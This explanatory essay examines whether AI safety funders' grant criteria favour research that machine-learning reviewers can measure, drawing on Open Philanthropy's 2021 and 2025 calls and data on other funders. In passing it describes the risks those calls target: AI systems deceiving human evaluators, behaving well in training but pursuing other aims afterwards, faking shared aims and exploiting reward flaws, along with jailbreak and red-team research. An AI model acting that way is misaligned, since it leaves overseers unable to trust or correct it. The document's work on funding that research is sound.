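# How AI Safety Funders Choose Research, and Whether Their Criteria Favour Work That Machine Learning Can Measure

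## What AI safety funders pay for and what makes research legible to them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. Work on giving a system the aims its developers intend is called alignment. AI companies do a good deal of safety research themselves. Much of the rest depends on grants from a small number of foundations and government bodies, whose staff must decide which proposals are good. They can most easily judge publication records, experiments and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare systems or methods). Some safety research produces none of these. The researchers publish on internet forums or work in branches of mathematics that few people in machine learning know. Whether funders' criteria have hindered or helped them is an open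 question.

Research agendas, the linked problems and methods that a group pursues over several years, differ widely in AI safety partly because researchers are preparing for different kinds of AI. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical projects, *Request for Proposals*, rests on two expectations. The first is that language-model agents of roughly human ability will soon do much of the work of offices and laboratories. Similar agents already exist, so researchers can attack them, examine their internals and count how often they misbehave. The second is that AI will become far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that most present techniques would fail on such AI, because those techniques depend on the AI being unable to outwit its overseers, and they wanted "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence today,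 but theory is one way to study it in advance.

The resulting list of 21 research areas runs from finding inputs that make a language model break its rules to the theory of why a trained network generalises in one way rather than another. Agent foundations is even further from experimental work. It is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would hold beliefs, reason about itself and act, and has mainly been done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

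### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of AI safety research. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and its earlier calls and grants carry that name. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that the organisation had spent most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures and now wanted to advise many donors. In AI safety, it still works largely for Good Ventures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice by the time it changed its name, but mostly to global health. Good Ventures holds about $10 billion,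 by the estimate in Forbes India's *Change agents*, and Moskovitz has roughly $11 billion more.

Coefficient Giving's spending grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Decisions have also become quicker, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

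Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, works mostly through universities. Its first round of safety grants, which it announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), went to 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency funded by Congress, ran a dedicated safety programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, but has since archived it. The agency's general budget is much larger. *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* (Jamison, 2026) describes a single funding announcement, which spans all of science and engineering.

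Britain has two public funders in the field. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs high-risk research and gives the person running each programme unusual freedom. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced models and makes grants for alignment research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, each evaluator, or "Recommender", states how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn states in the same form how much he wants to defer to each Recommender. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the result. One enthusiastic group of Recommenders can therefore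 get an applicant funded even if others pass it over. In 2025 the six Recommenders on the main track proposed $12,000 for PIBBSS, which brings scholars from other disciplines into AI safety, while the three on a separate "freedom" track proposed $1,002,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is now closing, made small grants, often to individuals without institutional backing. Its managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others made safety grants when it started in 2017 and that several high-volume programmes now do. A successor with a new full-time team will fund much of the same work, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

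| Funder | Kind of body | Source of money | Rough scale | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Philanthropic funder and adviser | Chiefly Good Ventures | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | The grant's investigator and usually one other person |
| Schmidt Sciences | Nonprofit | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million in its first safety round, February 2025 | Programme staff |
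| NSF | US federal agency | Congress | $1.5 billion announced in August 2026 for all science and engineering, with no separate sum for safety | NSF programme directors, after outside experts rate proposals |
| ARIA | UK research agency | UK government | £59 million for Safeguarded AI as a whole | The programme director |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government institute | UK government and partners | £15 million for its Alignment Project at launch, July 2025 | Institute staff, with expert reviewers |
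| LTFF | Fund within the charity EA Funds | Donations | Just under $35 million from 2017 to 2026; closing | Fund managers |
| SFF | Organiser of grant rounds | Jaan Tallinn | $34 million in 2025; $20–40 million expected in 2026 | Recommenders (twelve in 2025), then Tallinn |

These totals cover different kinds of work. Coefficient Giving's includes computer security and the training of newcomers as well as technical research. SFF also funds policy work, journalism and biosecurity, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* reports that 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI work of any kind. Coefficient Giving is still clearly the largest funder. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times what the LTFF gave away in its whole existence, so its criteria are the most likely to shape the field. Smaller funders may matter more to an agenda with only a dozen people, because a grant too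 small for Coefficient Giving to consider can pay for a tenth of them.

### What "legible to machine learning" means

Research is legible to machine learning when ordinary machine-learning reviewers can judge it through experiments on models, benchmarks, code or papers at the main conferences. This definition assumes a reviewer with a doctorate in machine learning, no prior interest in the research agenda and an afternoon to spare. Legibility depends on the reader, so work that this reviewer can't judge may be perfectly legible to someone else.

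Donors use "legible" more loosely, for anything whose worth an outsider can see. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and three-time SFF Recommender, urges donors to back causes they believe in even where these are "illegible or obscure". Mowshowitz (2025) also admits in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that this is difficult. He spent well over the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he fell back on heuristics. A funder in that position has good reason to rely on other people's judgement, such as that of the reviewers who accept papers at a well-known conference.

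Forum-native research is first published, and mostly discussed, on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, without peer review. LessWrong is a public discussion site whose users have long been interested in AI, and the Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for researchers. Legibility depends on who can judge the work. Forum-native research is often illegible, but a forum post that reports a careful experiment on a public model, with code, is legible. A paper in a logic journal may be illegible even though it isn't forum-native.

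Legible research is easy to mistake for good research. A reviewer can confirm that a benchmark is sound, well documented and new without learning whether a high score has anything to do with safety. When Schmidt Sciences launched its programme, it complained that existing safety benchmarks were limited, even though they were highly legible.

Research can be legible without being empirical. Machine-learning conferences accept pure theory, such as a proof that a training method converges, because their reviewers know the standard assumptions and can see what is new. But if someone spends months talking to a chatbot and records real and surprising behaviour in a long essay, a reviewer who finds no controlled comparison in it will not know how to judge it, even though it is full of observations.

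Legibility is also different from clear writing. A lucid essay on what a superintelligent system would want may offer nothing to check. Many conference papers are nearly unreadable but are still accepted, because reviewers know to look at the table of results.

Three kinds of work show where the definition draws its line.

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. It specified sets of tasks that good methods should be able to solve. For a benchmark paper, a researcher might train small networks to carry out known algorithms, release them, and score existing methods on how well they recover the algorithms. A reviewer can download the networks, rerun the methods, look for ways to cheat the scoring, and compare the results with earlier work. These checks make the paper legible even to a reviewer who thinks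 interpretability will never make an AI system safe.

Formal verification proves that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing only samples some of them. ARIA currently invites teams to build software whose key security properties have machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about the attacker. A small, trusted program checks every step of such a proof, so its correctness is more certain than any benchmark result. But an ordinary machine-learning reviewer cannot tell whether the theorem was hard or routine to prove, or whether the specification leaves out the attack that matters. Specialists in formal methods can judge both, so the work is legible to an established discipline with its own journals, conferences and professorships.

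A funder can deal with such a case by finding different referees. The NSF's safety programme left room for such work by accepting analysis backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both. A funder can also rely on a researcher's reputation, which can be faster and doesn't require reading the mathematics. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation, though how much the medal counted is unknown.

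In 2023 the researcher Andrew Critch published a LessWrong post on agent foundations that applies a lemma by James Payor to a group of programs that can read one another's code. According to the lemma, if a suitable logic proves □(□x → x) → x, where □x means "x is provable", then it also proves x. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that "if it is provable that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate". When x is the statement that they all cooperate, this rule supplies the lemma's premise, so they all cooperate without having to trust one another in advance.

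The proof takes about half a dozen lines of standard modal logic, and a logician could check it quickly. Calling it safety research assumes that facts about idealised proof-searching programs will bear on the neural networks that companies build. Neither a logician nor a machine-learning reviewer can check that assumption, and the reviewer has no experiment to rerun. Most readers with a considered opinion take part in the same discussions. Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators recommended $202,000 for Payor's research in 2025, about half of it from the main track, where two of the six Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. The recommendation may reflect expert judgement or a small group approving of its own work, and it is very hard to tell which from outside.

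A claim to relevance that nobody can test arguably deserves a low score, and a reviewer's difficulty in judging it may be partly the author's fault. But the same objection applies to research on today's models, because its results have to carry over to far more capable models before they help with superintelligence, and nobody can test that step yet. Reviewers accept it more easily because the rest of the paper is so much more solid.

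### The head start of legible research

Legible work had an advantage before any safety funder wrote down a criterion. The main machine-learning conferences recruit many of their reviewers from their authors and give them several papers to judge within a few weeks. With so little time, reviewers look for a comparison that shows a clear gain over earlier methods. Authors who provide one get their papers accepted, and many of them apply the same standard when they review the next year's papers. Forum posts don't go through this process. An author can rewrite a post as a conference paper, but that may take months, and reviewers may then object that it has no experiments.

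University hiring adds to this effect. Hiring committees count papers at known venues, so doctoral students need such papers to have a chance of a post. A student who likes two topics equally has a strong reason to choose the one that will lead to these papers. Those who get posts can then apply for grants that go mainly to universities, and they train new students.

AI companies also favour experimental research, and they have more money than the funders. They hire people who have shown that they can run experiments on large models, and they have the models and computers those experiments need. A theorist whose best work is a series of forum posts gets fewer job offers from them. To help outside groups compete with these companies for talent, Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries.

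Illegible research has the advantage of being cheap. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million buys about ten years of one person's work, and a researcher who needs only a whiteboard has no computing costs on top of that. At that rate, Payor's $202,000 would last about two years. A small donor can therefore keep an unfashionable agenda going, but can't give its researchers other career options.

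The head start also makes a funder's list of grants a poor guide to its preferences. If nine in ten grants go to legible projects, the funder may be favouring them, or nine in ten applications may have been legible. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many legible and less legible proposals the funder received and comparing their success rates.

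## How to measure whether a funder strengthens or weakens a preference

The selection ratio is the funding rate of forum-native proposals divided by the funding rate of legible ones. A ratio of 1 means both kinds of proposal are funded at the same rate, and a ratio below 1 means the funder favours legible work.

In an invented example, a hundred researchers apply to a funder, 80 with legible proposals and 20 with forum-native ones. The funder backs 24 of the legible proposals (30%) and 3 of the forum-native ones (15%), so its selection ratio is 15/30, or 0.5. Forum-native proposals make up 20% of the applications but 11% of the grants.

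American regulators have long used a similar ratio to look for discrimination in hiring. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally sees evidence of "adverse impact" when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The agency moved to withdraw this guidance in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The guidance never applied to grants, and funders may prefer one kind of research even though employers may not prefer one race. But the threshold gives some idea of scale, and 0.5 is far below 0.8. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 17.1% of applications from Black scientists and 29.3% of those from white scientists between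 2000 and 2006, a ratio of 0.58.

Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. If the invented funder had given every proposal the same 30% chance, it would still have backed three or fewer of the 20 forum-native ones about one time in nine. Schmidt Sciences' first safety round also made 27 grants, so real programmes can be this small. The Austrian Science Fund warns that approval rates in small programmes fluctuate a lot from one meeting to the next (FWF, 2026). Pooling several rounds makes the ratio more reliable.

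The EEOC also warns that special recruiting can make an applicant pool unusual. A funder that advertises on LessWrong for the first time may attract many beginners and reject most of them, which would lower its ratio even though it has become more open to forum-native work.

### Two baselines

The selection ratio compares a funder's grants with its own applicants. Measuring the funder's effect on the whole field requires comparing the field as it is with the field as it would be without that funder.

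Suppose other funders in the invented example back 60 legible projects and no forum-native ones. This funder's 27 grants then raise the forum-native share of the field from zero to 3.4% (3 of 87 projects). The grants therefore strengthen the preference for legible work on the applicant baseline but weaken it on the field baseline. A critic who cites the rejected forum-native applicants and a defender who cites the three who received grants can both be right.

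A funder raises the field's forum-native share when forum-native work makes up a larger share of its grants than of other funders' grants. If the other funders had backed 15 forum-native projects alongside their 60 legible ones, the field's forum-native share would have been 20% without this funder and just under 18% with it. Even a funder with a ratio of 2 can lower the share if so few forum-native researchers apply that they receive a smaller share of its grants than of other funders' grants.

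The field baseline is much harder to work out because funders react to one another, so it requires a guess about what everyone else would have done. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. If the other donor withdrew, the grantee might lose both dollars. A small donor may also look for work the large one has passed over, in which case its preference for unusual work is partly a response to the large funder's choices.

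It is nearly impossible to guess what the field would look like without Coefficient Giving, because it has also paid for scholarships and training that brought people into the field. Without it there would be fewer researchers of every kind, including some who now apply to other funders. This baseline also changes over time. In 2017, when few others made safety grants, three forum-native grants changed the make-up of the field more than three would now.

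### Applicants who adapt

Now suppose 8 of the 20 forum-native researchers notice who gets funded and rewrite their proposals as machine-learning projects. The funder still backs 30% of legible proposals and 15% of forum-native ones.

| Invented example | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Legible applicants | 80 | 88 |
| Forum-native applicants | 20 | 12 |
| Expected legible grants | 24 | 26.4 |
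| Expected forum-native grants | 3 | 1.8 |
| Selection ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forum-native share of the funder's grants | 11% | 6% |
| Forum-native share of the field | 3.4% | 2.0% |

When eight of the 20 forum-native applicants rewrite their proposals, the ratio stays the same but expected forum-native grants fall by 40%. The funder has to pay for about one more grant overall. Each of the eight has doubled their chance of being funded, so applicants have a clear incentive to rewrite. Rejection rates don't capture this effect, because the people the funder has influenced most are no longer among the forum-native applicants it rejects. If all 20 rewrote their proposals, the funder would have no forum-native proposals to reject.

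Something like this seems to have happened at the European Research Council, which the European Commission set up in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Stephan and Wang (2022) analysed about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. They counted a paper as highly novel if it cited together journals that no earlier paper had, and if the distance between those journals put it in the top 1% of its field. Applicants with at least one such paper in the previous five years were less likely to win a grant. Early-career applicants rejected at the final stage then cut back on highly novel research, which Veugelers, Stephan and Wang cautiously call a "lesson learned".

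However, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data on the NIH's targeted calls and estimated that moving a scientist even to a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of money. So some AI safety researchers who rewrite a proposal probably just add an experiment and carry on with much the same ideas, which would harm an agenda less than the table implies. But a theorist who does spend two years building benchmarks is not working on agent foundations during that time, and may never return to it.

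Others may give up on applying, though this isn't inevitable either. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) compared applicants to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for collaborative breakthrough research, with 15,121 scientists at Swiss universities who had never applied. Scientists with a novel paper in the previous three years were more likely to apply, even though they then received lower scores and fewer grants. SINERGIA is aimed at established researchers, who can withstand a rejection more easily than someone living on a six-month stipend.

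A funder can look for adaptation by following the same people from one round to the next. This is fairly easy with forum-native researchers, because their earlier work is public and dated. Anyone with the proposals could compare them with what the applicants were posting a year before.

### Better, or only easier to judge

A low ratio doesn't prove that a funder prefers legibility as such, because the legible proposals may have been better. If 30% of the legible proposals in the invented example deserved funding and 15% of the forum-native ones did, a perfect judge would produce the same ratio of 0.5.

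They may also have been more relevant. A funder that expects language-model agents to become dangerous soon has a reason to fund research on them regardless of how easily reviewers can check the results. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Open Philanthropy had put most agent foundations work below its funding bar "for whatever reason". The reason could have been poor quality, low relevance or illegibility.

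Research on novelty in science funding is the closest well-studied parallel, and it leaves the same question open. Veugelers and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard Medical School in which reviewers gave lower marks to more novel proposals. Ayoubi and colleagues note that the reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, so an applicant's reputation can't explain the result. At the European Research Council, the penalty for novelty held even among applicants who had written one of the most cited 1% of papers in their field, so weak researchers probably don't explain all of it. But Veugelers and colleagues didn't have the proposals or the reviewers' scores, and a strong researcher can submit a weak proposal. Ayoubi and Pezzoni, two of the economists who studied SINERGIA, later wrote that they had not shown "whether grant panels are justified in their decisions".

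Some evidence suggests that panels pick better applicants. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) mentions a German biomedical funder whose successful applicants were cited more than those it rejected. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compared two funders' decisions with applicants' productivity and found that productivity supported the decisions at the European Molecular Biology Organization but not at the other funder. It also quotes a review of Canadian health grants, which concluded that "many of the rejected proposals are no worse than many of the funded ones".

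All of these scientists publish in journals. A researcher who has published only forum posts is further from what a normal panel expects, so the penalty could be larger for them. It could also be smaller, because some AI safety funders read the forums.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Reviewers' scores are most useful when reviewers rate several qualities separately. *NIH peer review* found that scores on individual criteria fully accounted for the racial gap in overall scores, so the agency at least knows where to look next. In AI safety, it would be revealing if specialists and machine-learning reviewers disagreed about the same forum-native proposals but agreed about the legible ones. If both groups thought the forum-native proposals were weak, the funder would have a good defence.

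Rejected applications allow a more direct test. A funder could mix them with successful ones, hide the outcomes and ask new experts to rate them all. Researchers who can't do this usually use regression, a statistical method that compares applicants who are alike in other ways, such as their institution and past success. But if they compare only applicants with equal publication records, they will miss any preference that works through those records.

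The reasons reviewers give for their decisions are the easiest evidence to collect. "The argument assumes what it sets out to prove" is a complaint about quality, while "no experiments" is a complaint about legibility unless the research question calls for experiments. But reviewers may give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds.

Later results should show whether a funder holds forum-native proposals to a higher standard, at least near the funding threshold. If it does, the forum-native proposals that barely get funded should turn out better on average than the legible ones that barely get funded. But "better" is hard to measure. Citations are unsuitable because machine-learning papers collect them from a far larger community, and Veugelers and colleagues cite evidence that even novel journal papers take longer than others to gain recognition. Grants also help people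 produce results, so simply comparing winners with losers makes the funder's judgement look better than it is.

Little of this evidence is public in AI safety. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, but it covers only awards. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts these by type of research, mostly going by the name of each grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes nine proposals close to its funding threshold. Two of the applicants have published in "major ML venues", and none of the descriptions mentions a forum post. However, the fund fictionalised the cases to protect applicants and didn't reveal which of them it had accepted, or why. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund's successor plans to report quarterly on what it funds and why, but reasons for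 rejections would be at least as useful.

Even the Austrian fund's figures, which cover both applications and approvals, would not be enough, because somebody would still have to classify every application, including the rejected ones, as legible or forum-native.

### Where a preference can enter

The EEOC tells employers whose overall figures show a gap to examine each part of their selection process. Doing so can show where the gap arises. At the NIH, an earlier analysis had found that Black scientists tended to apply with topics that won less funding, which raised the question of whether reviewers disliked those topics. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) re-examined 96,697 applications and found that reviewers had scored the topics about as well as others. The NIH had sent more of these applications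 to institutes that could fund a smaller proportion of what they received. Award rates ranged from 6% at some institutes to 15% at another. An AI safety funder with a generous budget for evaluations and a small one for theory could likewise have a low ratio even if none of its reviewers preferred either.

Ratios at successive stages multiply. Four stages with a ratio of 0.8 each would all just pass the four-fifths test, but together they give 0.41. A preference can enter a grant programme at six points:

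1. Scope. The topics in a call determine who considers applying. Scientists respond much more to calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Myers, so a list of experimental topics will mostly attract experimenters. People who never apply don't count in the selection ratio.

2. Eligibility. Some funders pay only universities or registered organisations, which excludes independent researchers whatever they work on. Rules can also have an effect without being absolute. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing manager writes in *Closing the LTFF* that grants to individuals were among those that created legal complications, and that he gradually adjusted what he was willing to consider.

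3. Applicants. Each ERC panel sifts 100 to 200 short proposals and CVs in its first stage and passes a little over 20%. Veugelers and colleagues suspect that panels with so much to read fall back on citation counts and the standing of journals. A forum-native researcher may have neither to show. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), the journal version of their study, adds that the penalty for novelty was more marked for applicants outside the top host institutions.

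4. Outputs. If applicants must promise a dataset or a benchmark score, a theorist has to invent one or stay away. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) argues that judging researchers by how much they publish has a similar effect, since risky work tends to yield fewer papers.

5. Review. The choice of reviewers matters, and so does the way a funder combines their opinions. Unusual proposals tend to divide people. A panel that has to reach consensus may drop one that two members love and two dislike, and fund another that all four find acceptable.

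6. Renewal. The NIH funded 30.1% of renewals and 14.2% of new applications in the data that *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* reports. Part of that gap must come from earlier selection, since everyone seeking renewal has already won once. But a researcher who misses the first grant also misses the better odds later. If the invented funder renewed its forum-native grants at half the rate of its legible ones, the ratio from first application to second grant would be 0.25.

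## Setting the scope: Open Philanthropy's open calls for technical research

A funder that publishes a list of eligible topics rules out most possible projects before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran open calls for technical safety research in 2021 and 2025. Neither required applicants to hold a university post, so the choice of topics mattered more.

### The 2021 call for work on deep learning

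Open Philanthropy showed a draft of the first call to readers of the Alignment Forum in August 2021 and asked for comments. Its staff were willing to change most things but "unlikely to add or remove research directions at this stage". The final call came out that October. It was for projects working with deep learning systems, which are large neural networks trained on data, and each project had to fit one of four directions:

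1. Measuring and forecasting risks, such as a system's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward signal.
2. Better human feedback on tasks that people find too difficult or too slow to judge.
3. Interpretability.
4. Truthful and honest AI, which would avoid false statements, report what it believes and still do well on standard benchmarks.

Beckstead and Bergal, the staff members who wrote the call, were concerned with a future in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks. They worried that human evaluators would be unable to judge complex behaviour, that a system would learn to deceive them, and that a system could behave well throughout training but pursue other aims afterwards. All of these problems can arise when people train a neural network. Agent foundations studies ideal reasoners that nobody has trained, so it was out of scope however good the proposal. The call also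 had no separate research direction for theory about neural networks, though a theorist might have qualified under interpretability.

Applicants had to explain how their results would reduce the risk from actual AI systems, so a theorem about every rational agent would not have been enough by itself, even if it also covered agents made of neural networks. Five years later, the most capable systems are all large neural networks, so Open Philanthropy's bet on them has held up. That justifies spending a lot on research into such networks, but it is a weaker reason for excluding all other research. However, this was only one call, and Open Philanthropy also made grants outside it, including some to MIRI.

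Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and could work in universities, in companies or on their own. They described their project and any experiments in two to five pages. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients and a total of $16.6 million. Twenty-three recipients were at universities, counting the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and one was at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Eight worked on truthful AI, seven on feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks. The last, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, appears under "Other", so staff didn't require every project to fit one of the four directions.

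Nobody on the list was independent, but how many independent researchers applied is unknown.

The directions probably also depended on who was available to write them. The LessWrong version, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), credits two machine-learning researchers as co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt for the direction on measuring risks and Owain Evans for the one on truthful AI.

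### The 21 areas of the 2025 call

The second call was larger and listed many more research areas. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Staff divided the 21 areas into five groups. Five areas involved simulated attacks to find weaknesses in language models. Five more dealt with subtler misbehaviour, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Seven concerned what happens inside a network. Two came under "trust from first principles", by analogy with the tested theories that let people trust nuclear power plants and rockets. The last two, on conceptual research and on new agendas for aligning superintelligence, did not fit the other groups.

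Staff put a star beside the eight areas they were most eager to fund and a dagger beside three where they would have a high bar. A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out the eligibility criteria for most areas, along with preferences and example projects. (The initials stand for "technical AI safety" and "request for proposals".)

One way to sort the areas is by the evidence that would show a project had succeeded. An area is experimental if that evidence is mainly a measurement on a trained network of any size, theoretical if it is mainly a proof or a mathematical model, and "other" if it is mainly written argument or if staff left the matter open. Most areas can be classified from their eligibility criteria, and the rest from their preferences and example projects.

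| Main evidence | Areas | Starred | Unmarked | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | 18 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Theory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

Two of the experimental areas could almost be classed as theory. One is estimating how often a model will do something so rare that testers could sample its outputs for years without seeing it. The methods are mathematical, and staff recommended the area to people with "strong theoretical backgrounds", but they preferred projects that checked the estimates against frequencies measured by brute force. The other is the study of toy models, which are networks small enough to understand completely, and some projects there could end in a proof. Moving both areas to the theory class would still leave 16 experimental areas, with seven of the eight stars between them.

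### What applicants had to show

The criteria could be very exact, as with unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. One team picks some facts and tries to make a model forget them. A second team, acting as the attacker, receives some of those facts and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The attackers then use any method they like, such as further training on the facts they were given, to make the model recall the ones they haven't seen. If they succeed, the knowledge was still in the weights. With this test, applicants and reviewers both knew what success would look like, though existing methods had failed it badly.

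But staff also imposed conditions that an ordinary machine-learning reviewer wouldn't. In most research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules, an attack succeeds if the model complies with a request it should have refused. Staff wanted cases where a model competently pursued a harmful goal, over several steps or in varied situations, because they expected blunders to disappear as models improved. For research on how networks represent concepts, they preferred substantially new methods to small changes that raise a familiar score. The call thus drew machine-learning researchers towards problems that their conferences might not have rewarded, but let them keep their usual methods.

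Staff didn't seem to mind where people had published. The guide cites blog and forum posts alongside conference papers. One area, the "psychology" of language models, covers how they choose between possible actions and mostly called for experiments. Even there, the guide's examples of work that would have been in scope include *Simulators*, a long conceptual essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus first posted on LessWrong.

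None of the eligibility criteria for the 18 experimental areas mentions past work, but conceptual researchers needed "a track record of clear writing on complex topics", and anyone with a new agenda for superintelligence needed a strong record in a difficult field with little feedback. Requiring a record is reasonable if nobody can check the results, because the researcher's history is then some of the best evidence available. But it would also make it much harder for a newcomer to get in with only a good idea than with a good experiment.

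### Whether agent foundations would qualify

The one clearly theoretical area is the study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one network rather than another when both would fit the training data equally well. They matter for safety because an honest network and one that only appears honest might behave identically during training. A good theory could predict which one training is more likely to produce.

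The guide's suggestions include work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models with many redundant parameters learn. The guide also lists the question of why networks perform much better on new data than the worst-case guarantees of classical learning theory imply. Theorists who publish at machine-learning conferences would recognise most of these problems, so this part of the list is also legible.

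Staff preferred experiments "wherever possible", at least for questions about today's language models. They wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave, and they expected to need theory more as AI advances. To be eligible, theorists had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims.

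Critch's post about programs that cooperate by finding proofs about one another would probably fail that requirement, since language models don't make decisions that way. It might also break the call's rule that every project had to study language models or offer insights "plausibly transferable" to them. Conceptual research was a more promising category, where staff "may also be interested" in foundational work on agency, such as how to identify an agent and which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflect on themselves. MIRI has worked on the second question for years. Applicants needed a strong record in philosophically difficult fields, and staff preferred proposals with some connection to experiments.

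Researchers could also apply under the area for entirely new agendas, where they had to name the threats they would address and argue that the central problems were tractable, "with some opportunity for real-world feedback". Staff would consider grants of three or six months just to plan a full project, which might suit a theorist whose ideas were still rough.

So agent foundations could qualify, but only in the areas marked with a dagger, which staff advised anyone considering more than one area to avoid. Someone who mainly studies jailbreaks and does some philosophy can easily follow this advice, but someone who works only on agent foundations would have to change subject.

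Staff set a high bar for conceptual research because they thought it had long exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because they admitted they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. They gave the same two reasons for the daggered experimental area, building more transparent kinds of language model, so they weren't simply hostile to work without experiments. For new superintelligence agendas, they cited a lack of clear progress and, again, doubts about their own expertise.

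The first reason is about the merit of the research, and the second is about whether grantmakers can judge it. The two are hard to separate because staff who can't tell good proposals from bad ones may also fail to notice progress, although they could still see that a field has produced few usable results without being able to rank its researchers. The second reason is easier to fix, because a funder can hire or consult people who know the subject.

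Some forum readers may have missed the warnings marked by daggers. A short announcement on LessWrong (Open Philanthropy, 2025) marked six areas with stars and none with daggers. A longer version on the Alignment Forum, which invited feedback on Open Philanthropy's priorities (Open Philanthropy, 2025), had a dagger beside conceptual research but none beside new superintelligence agendas in its opening summary.

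### The easy first step

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could send as many as they liked. Open Philanthropy expected to answer each within two weeks, invite full proposals for the promising ones, and decide on those proposals within roughly two more months. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for computing, a single project, a new university laboratory or a new organisation. Graduate students could apply, and so could people who had "barely thought about" the topics. Open Philanthropy ran a separate call for work on evaluating AI capabilities.

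A short form helps outsiders most, because professors write proposals as part of their job, whereas an independent researcher may be living on savings while writing one. The 2021 call had required at least two pages from every applicant, including those with no chance of funding.

However, a 300-word limit also favours work that the reader already understands. A plan to run a new attack on five models and compare it with the best existing attacks can be described almost fully in one sentence. Someone with an unfamiliar agenda may need all 300 words to explain why the question makes sense, leaving none to describe what they would do. Staff could always ask for more detail, but only after the initial description had interested them.

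Staff described the call as partly an experiment to learn about the demand for funding, but they could only learn about demand among people who thought they had a chance. Although staff expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas, they would give priority to research inside them, and few people will write a proposal that fits none of the listed areas.

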